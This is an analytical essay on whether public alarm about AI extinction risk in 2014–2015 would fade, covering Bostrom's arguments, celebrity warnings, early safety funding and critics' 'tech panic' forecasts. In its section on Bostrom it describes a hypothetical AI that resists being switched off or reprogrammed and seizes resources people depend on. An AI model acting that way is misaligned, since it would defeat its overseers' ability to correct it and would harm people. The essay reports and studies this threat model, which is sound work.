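# Forecasts that worry about extinction from AI would be a passing fad

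## The public alarm about superintelligence in 2014 and 2015

In 2014 and 2015 several famous scientists and businessmen, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, warned that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day become powerful enough to destroy humanity. The idea was decades old, but it had circulated mostly among philosophers, a few computer scientists and readers of science fiction. Some commentators predicted that the alarm would pass, as they thought earlier alarms about machines had. This "fad forecast" held that public and official attention would fall, stay low and leave no lasting institutions.

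Three terms recur in the debate. *Superintelligence* means a machine intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, described an *intelligence explosion* in 1965. He argued that a machine able to outdo any human at every intellectual activity could also design a better machine, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. That machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, includes the core of Good's passage and his remark that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make. The essay omits the rest of that sentence, which adds the condition that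 the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

### Bostrom's argument

Much of the alarm came from *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), a bestseller by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its central argument rests on two premises that Bostrom had already set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals.

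In the combined argument, engineers build a very capable system but specify its goal badly. In Bostrom's best-known example, the goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. The system's intelligence would not lead it to replace this goal with a wiser one. It would, however, have reasons to keep itself running, keep its goal unchanged, become more capable and acquire resources, because each of these would help it make more paper clips. Even without malice, it would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off or reprogramming it, and it would have a use for the land, energy and matter that people depend on. If the system is much more capable than its makers, they cannot count on correcting their mistake afterwards.

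Giving a machine a kinder-sounding goal does not obviously make it safer. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, repeated an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong in which a machine told to keep people "safe and happy" might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. The machine would be following its instructions, but people would wish they had given it different ones.

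How fast the machine improves matters a good deal, since a slow rise would give people time to notice and react. Bostrom treated the speed as a ratio:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. At first, human engineers supply the effort. Past what Bostrom termed the crossover point, the system itself supplies most of it, so effort grows along with intelligence. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in the same proportion, the two cancel and growth is steady. The speed of growth therefore depends heavily on how hard the later improvements are, which nobody knew. Brundage cited three doubters. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought that growing complexity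 might limit machines, as it perhaps limits brains. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology reliably speeds its progress. The economist Robin Hanson saw no single place at which to improve intelligence, and so no plausible way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

According to Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, Bostrom wrote in his preface that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near. He argued that work on making superintelligence safe should begin early, because it might arrive this century and the work might take a long time. AI researchers he surveyed with the philosopher Vincent Müller gave, on average, a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. Slate Star Codex reported these figures and warned that researchers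 who took the idea seriously may have been more likely to reply.

### How the worry reached the public

On 1 May 2014, with the Hollywood film *Transcendence* in cinemas, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) urged readers not to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction in *Stephen Hawking*, an article in The Independent. Hawking was the best-known physicist alive, and Stuart Russell is a co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The other two signatories, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, are also physicists. The four complained that little serious research on the problem existed outside four non-profit institutes, which shows how small the field was before the alarm. The institutes were the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the Future of Life Institute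 in Boston.

Most of the remarks that made headlines were answers to questions. Musk, who runs the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was taking questions at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014 when he guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014) reported the demon comparison, which became famous, and Musk's much less famous call for an international regulatory framework.

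On 2 December 2014, Stephen Hawking warned in a BBC interview that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." The BBC had asked him about the new software that helped him speak, which involved a basic form of AI, and he first praised such primitive systems. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he also briefly gave Good's reasoning, that such a machine would redesign itself ever faster and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

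Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also voiced concern during a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 28 January 2015. According to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, a user asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates expected machines to take over many jobs first, which he thought could be good, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later. He added that he did not understand "why some people are not concerned".

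None of the three worked on AI for a living, and famous people risk little by making a remark. If there had been nothing else, it would have been easy to forecast that the subject would drop out of the news within a year or two. But the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group founded only in 2014, was organising something more durable.

From 2 to 5 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, with support from CSER and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) covered jobs, law and the path to human-level AI, and included a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", at which Bostrom and Musk spoke. The organisers admitted no press. The meeting was unusual because it brought together people who had long worried about AI and people who were building it, including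 the three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought in 2014.

An open letter followed on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by its release, and the total number of signatories later passed 11,000. The press covered the letter at once, and *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) listed thirteen outlets that did so. On the forum LessWrong, where people had discussed such risks for years, someone posting about the conference slides expected "another extraordinary year for AI risk concerns going mainstream". That forecast was the opposite of the prediction that these concerns would be a passing fad.

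The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. It recommends research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and its only demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentions neither "extinction" nor "superintelligence". This wording helps to explain why people who thought the talk of superintelligence overblown could sign it, among them Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI. Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, helped to organise the conference and also signed the letter. Yet the BBC's *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat* quotes him on the prospect of losing control of AI: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." The number of signatures therefore measures support for safety research and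 is a poor measure of how many people feared extinction.

The letter brought in money. On 15 January Musk pledged $10 million to the institute for a research programme because, he said, leading AI researchers were now saying that safety was important. The institute received nearly 300 applications and announced 37 winners on 1 July 2015. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reported that the winners would share about $7 million over up to three years. Musk provided about $6 million of this, which left $4 million of his pledge for later. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had made risks from AI a priority that March, provided the other $1,186,000.

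Only some of the winners worked on superintelligence. One project was about keeping the interests of superintelligent systems in line with human values, and three were about machines that learn what people prefer by watching them. Others dealt with jobs, weapons, or AI systems that can explain their decisions. The sums were modest, and even the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, among the largest recipients, were to share £1 million, according to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). One of the smaller grants was the $49,310 that Grace (2015) announced for her forecasting project in *New funding for AI Impacts*. Together with another, smaller grant, it was enough to pay a part-time researcher until September 2016.

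Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the competition as the first formal call for proposals in the field. It also reports that the timetable was tight, the budgets were small and some strong applicants withdrew. The withdrawals may be one reason why few of the winners worked on deep learning, the method behind most later progress in AI. In the summer of 2015, the field had its first cohort of paid researchers, two main donors and contracts that would run out by about 2018.

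### Four claims in one dismissal

Critics of the alarm tended to dismiss it whole. Their dismissals mix four claims, which need different evidence:

1. Attention to existential risk from AI will fall and stay low.
2. The alarm will leave no lasting institutions.
3. The worry is mistaken: AI will not threaten humanity's survival, for instance because no intelligence explosion is possible or because people will keep control.
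4. The worry is premature: dangerous AI, if it ever comes, is too far off to be worth much effort now.

The fad forecast consists only of the claims about attention and institutions. These are predictions about people, and anyone can check them against newspapers, opinion polls, speeches, laws and budgets. Horvitz's remark about control concerns a separate question about machines, which is whether the worry is mistaken. He could hold that view and still help build up safety research, as he did.

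The claim that the fear was groundless was easily confused with the forecast that it would fade, because someone who is sure a fear is groundless will naturally expect other people to find this out and lose interest. This assumes that public attention follows the truth at a reasonable pace, and it often doesn't. People can worry for generations about something that never happens, or lose interest in a real danger. So even if attention to AI risk has lasted, that doesn't show that Bostrom was right, nor would a collapse in attention by 2018 have refuted him.

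The charge that the alarm was premature is harder to square with the forecast of a passing fad. Slate Star Codex found sceptics repeatedly arguing that AI was nowhere near human level and that there was no obvious path to it. If that was why the alarm could not hold people's interest, interest should come back once the machines improve. Critics who said "too early" therefore had a reason to expect a lull, but also a reason to doubt that it would be permanent.

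A distant date also doesn't settle whether early work is wasted, because that depends on how long the work would take. If superintelligence is fifty years away, developing the means of controlling it can wait if that would take ten years, but can't wait long if it would take forty. Brundage complained that many of the 2015 op-eds listed the limitations of current AI without comparing these two lengths of time.

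The forecast that attention would stay low should be tested against attention to extinction or to losing control of very capable systems, not general interest in AI or worries about jobs, bias or privacy. "Low" should mean roughly the level before May 2014, when the subject was confined to four small institutes and their readers. Because the forecast was about whether attention would last, a few quiet years can't confirm it, and neither can one month of heavy coverage refute it if the subject then disappeared again. The forecast is supported if coverage, public concern and official interest fell after 2015 and were still near the old level at the end of 2026. It is undermined if they returned to the level of early 2015 or higher and stayed there for years, particularly if governments took part. Hostile attention counts too, so a politician who campaigns against "doomers" is evidence against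 the forecast.

The four institutes and the grants of 2015 are the starting point for testing the forecast against what happened to institutions. The forecast gains support if such bodies turned to other subjects or closed when their first donors left, and if governments created none of their own. Bodies with regular budgets, permanent staff or legal duties count against it if they survive a change of government or fashion. An office's name is weak evidence, because an office can keep its name after losing its purpose or continue the same work under a new name. The Future of Life Institute's growth from a group of volunteers to more than 35 full-time staff, the figure now given beneath Kumar's announcement, is slight evidence against the forecast.

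The fad forecast predicts both that public attention will fade and that no lasting institutions will form, but either could happen without the other. A few rich donors could keep research institutes open for decades after the public lost interest, or the public could stay frightened while governments created no institutions. Read strictly, the forecast fails in either case. Scoring attention and institutions separately is fairer to the critics, since someone who was right about only one had still understood something.

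## Why earlier waves of fear suggested this one would pass

People who expected the alarm of 2014 and 2015 to fade argued mostly from history. Earlier generations had also feared machines, and their fears had faded without the predicted disaster. People could make this argument without judging Bostrom's premises, because it relied on a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new one will turn out. If the alarm about superintelligence belonged with the earlier scares, it would probably fade too.

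### Hanson's recurring booms

Robin Hanson, the economist who doubted that one AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, was caught up in one of the earlier waves himself. Around 1983 an article on AI helped persuade him to leave a physics doctorate for an AI job at Lockheed, the aerospace company. By about 1986 he was disillusioned with academic research and wrote a parable about it, which he reprinted in a late 2014 blog post, *This Time Isn't Different*. In the parable, a prospector shows a king a large gold nugget, and the king pays for a centre full of gold experts. The experts buy bulldozers, dig where the ground is convenient, and build demonstration hills within sight of the castle, stuffed with polished gold bars. After many years of little success, the king cuts off the money. A postscript adds that there really was gold in the hills, and that it is still there.

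The rest of the post is about jobs. Hanson wrote that booms like the one he had joined had come every few decades for centuries, and that in each one many people loudly announced that machines were about to put everyone out of work. Each time, machines then replaced people slowly and fairly steadily. The newspaper columnist David Brooks had just argued that this time was different because hardware was cheaper, algorithms were better and data was more plentiful. Hanson replied that the same had been true in most earlier booms.

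Hanson also offered a reason why impressive progress need not speed up job losses. Jobs differ in how capable a machine must be to do them, and he supposed that they are spread fairly evenly over many factors of ten. Suppose, for illustration, that the hardest job needs a machine 10²⁰ times as capable as the easiest, that jobs are spread evenly over those twenty factors of ten, and that machines become ten times as capable every five years. Machines would then become able to do another 5 per cent of all jobs every five years, a steady 1 per cent a year, even though their capability grows exponentially. A sudden wave of unemployment would require many jobs to be clumped at one level of difficulty. In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, a review of Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots*, Hanson (2015) saw no sign of such a clump ahead, since computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while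 the rate of job displacement held steady.

In the same review, Hanson recalled that top academics had attracted much press attention with such warnings in the 1960s, and that another wave followed in the 1980s. He also reported asking experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in twenty years. They typically answered that they had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson admitted that his survey was small and informal, and the calculation assumes a constant pace, which the people he was arguing with denied.

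Neither the post nor the review is about extinction. Hanson distinguished Ford, who feared specialised and rather stupid robots, from people who expected superintelligent machines to kill everyone. His next piece, *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* (Hanson, 2016), is about the money to be made from AI. He compared deep learning to an innovation that improves only the very largest pipes, which allows dramatic demonstrations even though most of the value of pipes lies in small ones. He had heard that most firms that thought they wanted advanced AI really needed simple statistics on cleaned-up data. A well-known estimate from 2013 put 47 per cent of American jobs at risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. Hanson reasoned that if that were right, firms should already be finding large new revenues in many fields. He heard instead that in the areas where prediction was worth most, most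 attempts to apply the new methods yielded less than the old methods would have. He concluded that the boom must soon bust, and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) he still thought it did not seem different from earlier booms.

Hanson did not apply the pattern to fears of a sudden AI takeover until 2023, after ChatGPT had set off a new round of worry. He now counted bursts of anxiety about automation roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s. New demonstrations had set off each burst, and the people who expected an explosion of automation had been wrong every time. He was answering the fear that an intelligence explosion in one small project would make that project more powerful than the rest of the world combined before anybody noticed that its goals had gone astray. Hanson granted that this was logically possible. But he argued that almost every innovation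 has been tiny compared with the world economy, and that in the three biggest changes he could name (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) large parts of the existing world grew together.

A record of false alarms about jobs is weak evidence on whether people could lose control of a very capable machine, because the two depend on different facts. It is better evidence on how the public behaves, since readers and editors may tire of both subjects in much the same way. Hanson argued that mass automation was far off, that an investment boom would end, and that the people who feared a takeover were mistaken. In his review of Ford's book, he described two bets on the American economy in 2025: $1,200 that labour's share of income would not go below 40 per cent, and $1,000 that computer and electronics hardware would not exceed 5 per cent of output. He was not really forecasting the public's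 behaviour, and he described no bet on how many people would be worried about AI. His posts support the fad forecast only if a reader also assumes that fear of AI depends on excitement about AI and will fade with it.

### The AI winters as precedents

The history of the field gives some support for that extra step. AI has had two large *AI winters*, periods when funding and interest fell sharply after disappointed expectations. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and Britain cut support for most university AI research. American military funders also became stricter in the 1970s. The second winter began in the late 1980s. Companies had bought "expert systems", programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and found them expensive to maintain and unreliable on unfamiliar cases. The market for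 the specialized computers that ran them collapsed.

In 2015, someone who remembered the two AI winters had good reason to expect a third, and superintelligence would probably have dropped out of the headlines during it. But the precedent supports expecting the fear to fade only if the technology disappoints, so anyone who relied on it was forecasting engineering progress as well as public opinion. The earlier winters were also periods when people lost interest in AI in general. Neither ended a widespread public fear of extinction from AI, because no such fear existed yet. And each winter was followed by a larger boom than the one before it, which fits the postscript to Hanson's parable better than its ending.

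### The tech panic cycle

In September 2015 Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn gave the historical argument its neatest form. They worked at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose stated mission is to promote policies that speed up innovation. The publisher's summary of their report, ITIF's *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), presents their model as a corollary of the *hype cycle*, a model from the research firm Gartner in which expectations of a technology peak, collapse and then recover to a modest level. Henwood (2015), in *Panic in Privacy City*, a post on the website of New Zealand's privacy commissioner, listed Gartner's phases, which include a "peak of inflated expectations", a "trough of disillusionment" and a final "plateau of productivity". Castro and McQuinn drew a similar curve for fear. The announcement of the report, ITIF's *New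 Report Illustrates How Overheated Rhetoric Creates a ‘Privacy Panic Cycle’* (2015), sets out four stages:

1. Trusting beginnings. Few people have the technology and few worry about it. The stage ends at the "point of panic", when privacy advocates raise the alarm.
2. Rising panic. Journalists, policymakers and others take up the advocates' claims and spread them, until fear peaks at the "height of hysteria".
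3. Deflating fears. Consumers now drive events. They get to know the technology and its benefits, and concern falls until the "point of practicality".
4. Moving on. The vast majority of people no longer believe the warnings. Then a new technology arrives, and since memories fade, the cycle begins again.

In a companion article ITIF (2015) borrowed a name for the people who start the panic, "privacy fundamentalists", from the privacy researcher Alan Westin.

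One of the ITIF report's historical cases was radio-frequency identification (RFID), small tags that a reader can detect at a distance. In the early 2000s the most extreme critics likened the tags to the biblical mark of the beast, and legislators in several American states introduced bills to regulate them, none of which passed. The policy scholar Adam Thierer had made much the same argument as ITIF two years earlier in a law review article, *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013), where he judged that the panic was largely over by the late 2000s. *The Sky is Not Falling* (Castro, 2015), produced for the launch of the ITIF report, charted the number of articles on RFID and privacy in two-year periods from 2000 to 2015. Counting articles is a sensible way to measure whether attention faded, but it can't show whether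 the tags were harmless.

Castro and McQuinn wrote about privacy, and the current technologies on their curve included drones, facial recognition and connected cars. Others applied the model to AI as a general "tech panic cycle", including the policy analyst Ryan Hagemann in 2017 and critics of the extinction warnings in 2023.

This transfer is weakest at the third stage. Fear of RFID tags could fade because people came across the tags in shops and nothing terrible happened, but in 2015 nobody could try out a superintelligence and find it harmless. Getting used to voice assistants and translation software might have calmed people, but they would have learned little from it about a machine far more capable than its makers. AI also keeps changing, so a public that has grown comfortable with one generation of systems meets a more capable one a few years later, whereas an RFID tag in 2010 did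 roughly what it had done in 2003.

### Thierer's causes of technopanics

Thierer defined a *technopanic* as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology, especially to its use by the young. Critics use the word for fears they consider out of proportion to the harm. To describe this disproportion, Thierer borrowed the idea of "threat inflation" from foreign policy studies, where it means an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify.

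He gave six causes, on top of a general human tendency to judge risks badly:

- Older people distrust what the young are doing.
- Nostalgia makes the past look better than it was.
- Bad news sells, both for the media and for advocates.
- Interest groups and companies profit from fear.
- Academics and intellectuals look down on what the masses enjoy.
- People overestimate how strongly media affect others compared with themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect.

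These causes reinforce one another. Thierer drew on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described how people who pick up a fear from others also amplify it by passing it on. Thierer also drew on the economist Julian Simon, who thought that experts' pessimistic claims come back from the media as something "everyone knows".

About half of the explanations listed for earlier fears fit the alarm about AI in 2014 and 2015. Bad news certainly attracted more attention, as Hawking's warning spread much further than his praise for simple AI. The institutes and grant applicants also stood to benefit financially from concern about the subject. But Musk and the founders of DeepMind were not nostalgic for a world without computers, and the fear had little to do with teenagers' behaviour. The third-person effect doesn't fit either, because people who fear extinction expect to be among the victims.

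Thierer was more tentative about why panics end. He suggested that technology may change too fast for each panic to last, that new fears may displace old ones, that the media and elites may get bored, or that people may simply adapt. He also suggested that panics were becoming shorter and milder, and called the subject "ripe for future study". New fears or boredom could have ended the alarm about superintelligence even if nobody learned that it was mistaken. This is a stronger argument for the fad forecast than the one about consumers getting used to a product, and it doesn't depend on how real the danger is.

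Thierer's account gives much less support to the forecast about institutions. He conceded that some panics do not pass quickly, and he quoted the sociologist Stanley Cohen, who founded the study of moral panics in the 1970s, as observing that some are forgotten while others have lasting effects on law and social policy. He also argued that an organisation set up to fight a threat tends to perpetuate itself by looking for new ones. His example was the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which Congress established in 1984. He praised much of its work but accused it of inflating its figures. If he was right about such organisations, the institutes could outlast the public's interest in AI risk.

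### How the critics chose their cases

Castro and McQuinn illustrated their cycle with the portable camera, the transistor and the RFID tag. People came to accept all three, so these examples can't show how often fears fade. To measure that, researchers would have to list fears about technology as they arose, before anyone knew the outcome, and then count how many faded.

The camera is an awkward example of a brief panic. Kodak's portable camera went on sale in 1888, and in 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained of "instantaneous photographs" in *The Right to Privacy*, the article on which American courts later built the law of privacy. People stopped being afraid of cameras, but the scare helped to create legal rights that still exist. *New ITIF Study on “Privacy Panics”* (Thierer, 2015), a review of the ITIF report, even lists torts among the existing remedies that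 make panic unnecessary. Worry about privacy in general did not fade either. In April 2016, seven months after the ITIF report came out, the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, under which national authorities can fine companies up to 4 per cent of their worldwide turnover. How long a panic lasts thus depends on whether one follows a gadget or the concern behind it, and fear of superintelligence might fade as fear of RFID tags did or last as worry about privacy has.

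Some technologies never reach the calming stage. ITIF cites a finding that seven in ten consumers would not use Google Glass, a head-mounted computer, because of privacy concerns. The device had already been discontinued, so people had no chance to get used to it. Nuclear power is a much larger example. Hanson himself complained in 2023 that regulations inspired by nightmare scenarios had kept most of its potential from being realised for seventy years. Whether or not those regulations are justified, they came from a fear of technology that lasted and led to permanent agencies.

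The hype cycle has a similar problem. ITIF calls the phenomenon so common that many people see right through it, but The Economist estimated in 2024, from Gartner's data, that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the full cycle. That estimate covers technologies rather than panics, but it suggests that a curve can become famous because people remember the cases that fit it. The analogy is also incomplete, because interest recovers after the collapse in Gartner's model, while Castro and McQuinn's curve of fear has no recovery.

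Calling the worry about superintelligence a technopanic also can't be evidence that it is exaggerated, because the label already assumes it is. If a fear counts as a technopanic only when it exceeds what a disinterested analysis would justify, someone has to do that analysis before applying the label. Thierer came close to this objection in his review. He complained that Castro and McQuinn never said what harm would be serious enough to be "worth actually panicking over", and admitted that he had often failed to say so too. Slaw's *Privacy Panic Cycle*, a short comment on a Canadian legal website, agreed that panics over new technology are common but said this was no reason to dismiss them as baseless. It recommended comparing the risks of the new technology with those of existing ones.

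### An illustration with Laplace's rule

A simple calculation, which is only an illustration, shows how much depends on the choice of cases. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance that something will happen again when there are few cases to go on. If it happened in s out of n past cases, the estimated probability for the next case is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

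The rule follows from treating every possible underlying rate, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely before adjusting for the cases observed. With no cases, it gives a probability of one half. The added 1 and 2 keep a short run of identical results from producing certainty.

Hanson's history includes automation scares in the 1930s, the 1960s and the 1980s. If all three count as having faded, then s = 3 and n = 3, and the chance that the next scare will fade is 4/5, or 80 per cent. The estimate changes if the alarm about superintelligence belongs in the wider class of warnings about technological catastrophe. If that class adds three concerns that have lasted for decades (nuclear war, climate change and engineered pathogens), then three of the six cases have faded, and the estimate drops to 4/8, or 50 per cent.

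| Past cases | Faded (s) | Total (n) | Estimated chance of fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three automation scares | 3 | 3 | 80% |
| The same, plus camera, transistor and RFID | 6 | 6 | 87.5% |
| Three automation scares plus three lasting concerns | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| Three lasting concerns only | 0 | 3 | 20% |

The same rule gives anything from 20 to 87.5 per cent, depending on which past cases are counted. Adding more faded scares would push the figure closer to 100 per cent without showing that those scares resemble this one. The disagreement is about which past cases do, and no formula can settle that.

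Defenders of the fad forecast could fairly object to the wider class because the lasting concerns in it all had visible evidence behind them. Two atomic bombs had destroyed cities, scientists had measured the warming of the planet, and natural epidemics had killed millions. In 2015 the worry about superintelligence rested only on an argument and some predictions, which made it look more like an automation scare. But the warnings were about survival rather than wages, and some of the people giving them were building the technology. A forecaster had to decide which of these features makes a worry last, and that choice affected the forecast far more than the arithmetic did. If visible harm makes a worry last, for example, the forecast should change as soon as AI systems begin to do visible harm.

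The scores for the automation scares are also open to dispute. By Hanson's own account, the worry came back every few decades, so one could just as well record that the 1930s scare returned in the 1960s, the 1960s scare in the 1980s and the 1980s scare in the 2010s. With three returns out of three, Laplace's rule gives an 80 per cent chance that a faded scare will come back. If the interval is about three decades, as Hanson says, attention should have dropped after a peak in 2015 and stayed low until around the 2040s.

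## What the critics of 2015 to 2017 predicted

In two short commentaries in 2017, Ryan Hagemann, a policy analyst at the Niskanen Center think tank in Washington, used the historical argument to predict that fear of AI would subside. Many other critics criticized the alarm from 2015 to 2017, but most of them made claims about machines or about what governments should do, and several expected the fear to grow.

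### Hagemann's two forecasts

*The Creeping Hysteria Over Artificial Intelligence* (Hagemann, 2017) appeared on 17 April 2017, after a Morning Consult poll of 2,200 American adults. In the poll, 73 per cent of Democrats, 74 per cent of Republicans and 65 per cent of independents wanted national regulation of AI. Hagemann took this agreement across parties as a sign of growing anxiety. Following a graphic by Thierer, he placed AI in the "rising panic" stage of Castro and McQuinn's cycle and warned that the peak was still to come. But he wrote that "the anti-AI frenzy will inevitably pass". He expected people to get so used to the benefits of AI that they could not imagine life without it, as they had with cameras, RFID tags and smartphones.

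The poll is weak evidence of a panic, because people can want rules for a technology while being calm about it, as most are about aircraft. Hagemann acknowledged that the poll did not show what worried people. He guessed that they were worried about driverless cars, loss of privacy and lost jobs, and added that people find it hard to trust systems whose decisions even their makers cannot explain. Extinction is not on his list. The April forecast is therefore about fear of AI in general, and it could have come true even if worry about extinction lasted. A week later the Washington Examiner reprinted most of the argument as *Time to stop panicking about artificial intelligence* (Hagemann, 2017), which brought the forecast to newspaper readers.

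That July, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI threatened humanity's existence and asked them to regulate it in advance. Hagemann (2017) replied on 21 July in *Have We Reached Peak AI Hysteria?*, this time writing about extinction. He named Musk, Bostrom and Hawking, and judged that the country was in the middle of a full techno-panic. Based on history, he thought people were probably "on the cusp of a period of deflating dread". He stated the forecast about attention more clearly than any other critic of the period.

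In three months Hagemann had moved the peak from the future to the present and softened "inevitably" to "probably". His only new evidence was Musk's speech. He didn't say when the dread should have fallen or how to measure it, although "on the cusp" must mean something like the next year or two.

Hagemann gave two reasons for calm, and they lead to different long-run forecasts. One was familiarity, which might calm people for good. The other was that advanced AI was still distant, which would calm people only until the machines improved. He cited a 2016 White House report that called it very unlikely that machines would match the breadth of human intelligence within 20 years. He had also relied on distance in an earlier submission to the White House, *Public Interest Comment* (Hagemann, 2016), which mentioned fears of a "Terminator"-style future. The Niskanen Center's summary of that submission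 put more advanced AI "many years (possibly decades) away", but concluded that policymakers should start thinking about the issues now.

Musk wanted a government agency that would first study AI and then regulate it. Hagemann advised against new rules because they would drive research abroad, but he did not predict whether governments would create such an agency. His forecast did support his advice, since a law passed during a brief panic will stay in force after the panic ends. Legislators who followed the advice would also have helped to bring about the outcome that the fad forecast predicts for institutions.

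### Critics who expected the panic to grow

ITIF, the think tank that described the panic cycle, gave an annual Luddite Award for the year's worst anti-technology ideas. In December 2015 it put ten nominees to a public vote, and in January 2016 it announced that "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" had won with 27 per cent. An even split would have given each nominee 10 per cent, but most votes still went to other nominees. ITIF's announcement does not include the number of voters, and people who vote in such a contest are unlikely to be typical. They were also choosing the worst idea, not predicting how long it would last.

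When ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, announced the result, he predicted that doomsday scenarios would frighten policymakers and the public, and would probably erode support for AI research. He did not predict that the alarm would fade, and he saw an "increasingly pervasive neo-Luddite impulse" in society. ITIF also nominated the governor of California for vetoing RFID chips in driving licences. Three months earlier ITIF had used RFID as a historical example of its cycle, yet by its own account resistance to the tags was still affecting policy in 2015.

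Press coverage confused who had won the award. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, counted more than 1,000 signatories of an open letter against autonomous weapons among the winners, but ITIF had listed campaigners against "killer robots" as a separate nominee. Anyone using headlines to measure attention to AI risk also has to separate these two groups.

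Thierer had helped to popularise the idea of technopanics, which made him a likely person to forecast that worry about AI would fade. Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017) wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. (Russell here is Raymond Russell, not the textbook author who signed the 2014 article with Hawking.) They blamed dystopian fiction for much of the public's fear, but conceded that some experts had made doomsday predictions "more tethered in reality", and cited Bostrom's book as the example. They wrote that superintelligence was "not guaranteed" and that even human-level AI was "by no means inevitable", which is much milder than saying that the danger is imaginary.

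Their historical argument is about work. Aristotle imagined tools that would make servants unnecessary, a fifteenth-century monk complained that the printing press threatened monastic life, and in 1963 Life magazine announced a "point of no return" for workers on its cover. New jobs appeared each time, and the Mercatus paper predicts that society will adapt again. Thierer and his co-authors also remarked that this kind of pessimism had recurred more often as technological progress sped up. If so, each panic may pass, but the next one comes sooner, which gives little reason to expect attention to stay low.

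They also listed proposals for a federal AI agency, a Federal Robotics Commission and a National Algorithmic Technology Safety Administration, and argued against giving such bodies broad powers to block new technology. A year earlier, in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Thierer and Castillo (2016) had warned the White House against regulating "hypothetical problems that may not ever come about", because they thought regulators trusted too much in their ability to predict the future. The same caution would apply to a prediction that the fears will vanish. Castillo O'Sullivan summarised the Mercatus paper in Reason's *Save the Robots from the Humans!* and feared that the worries "could become a full-blown technopanic". She reported that worries about existential risk and discrimination were increasingly outpacing the older worry about jobs. She added that if worse came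 to worst, people could always unplug the machines, but Bostrom argues that a very capable machine would have a reason to prevent this.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, applied the panic cycle at about the same time as Hagemann but reached a different conclusion. In The Week's *America is on the verge of a tech panic*, he described Thierer's bell-shaped curve all the way down to "moving on", but thought Americans were probably still on the rising side, "with the worst yet to come". He cited research that classed 37 per cent of Americans as technophobes, though a single figure cannot show whether fear is rising or falling. Hagemann had no better evidence for his peak, and the model gave no way to tell which of them was right.

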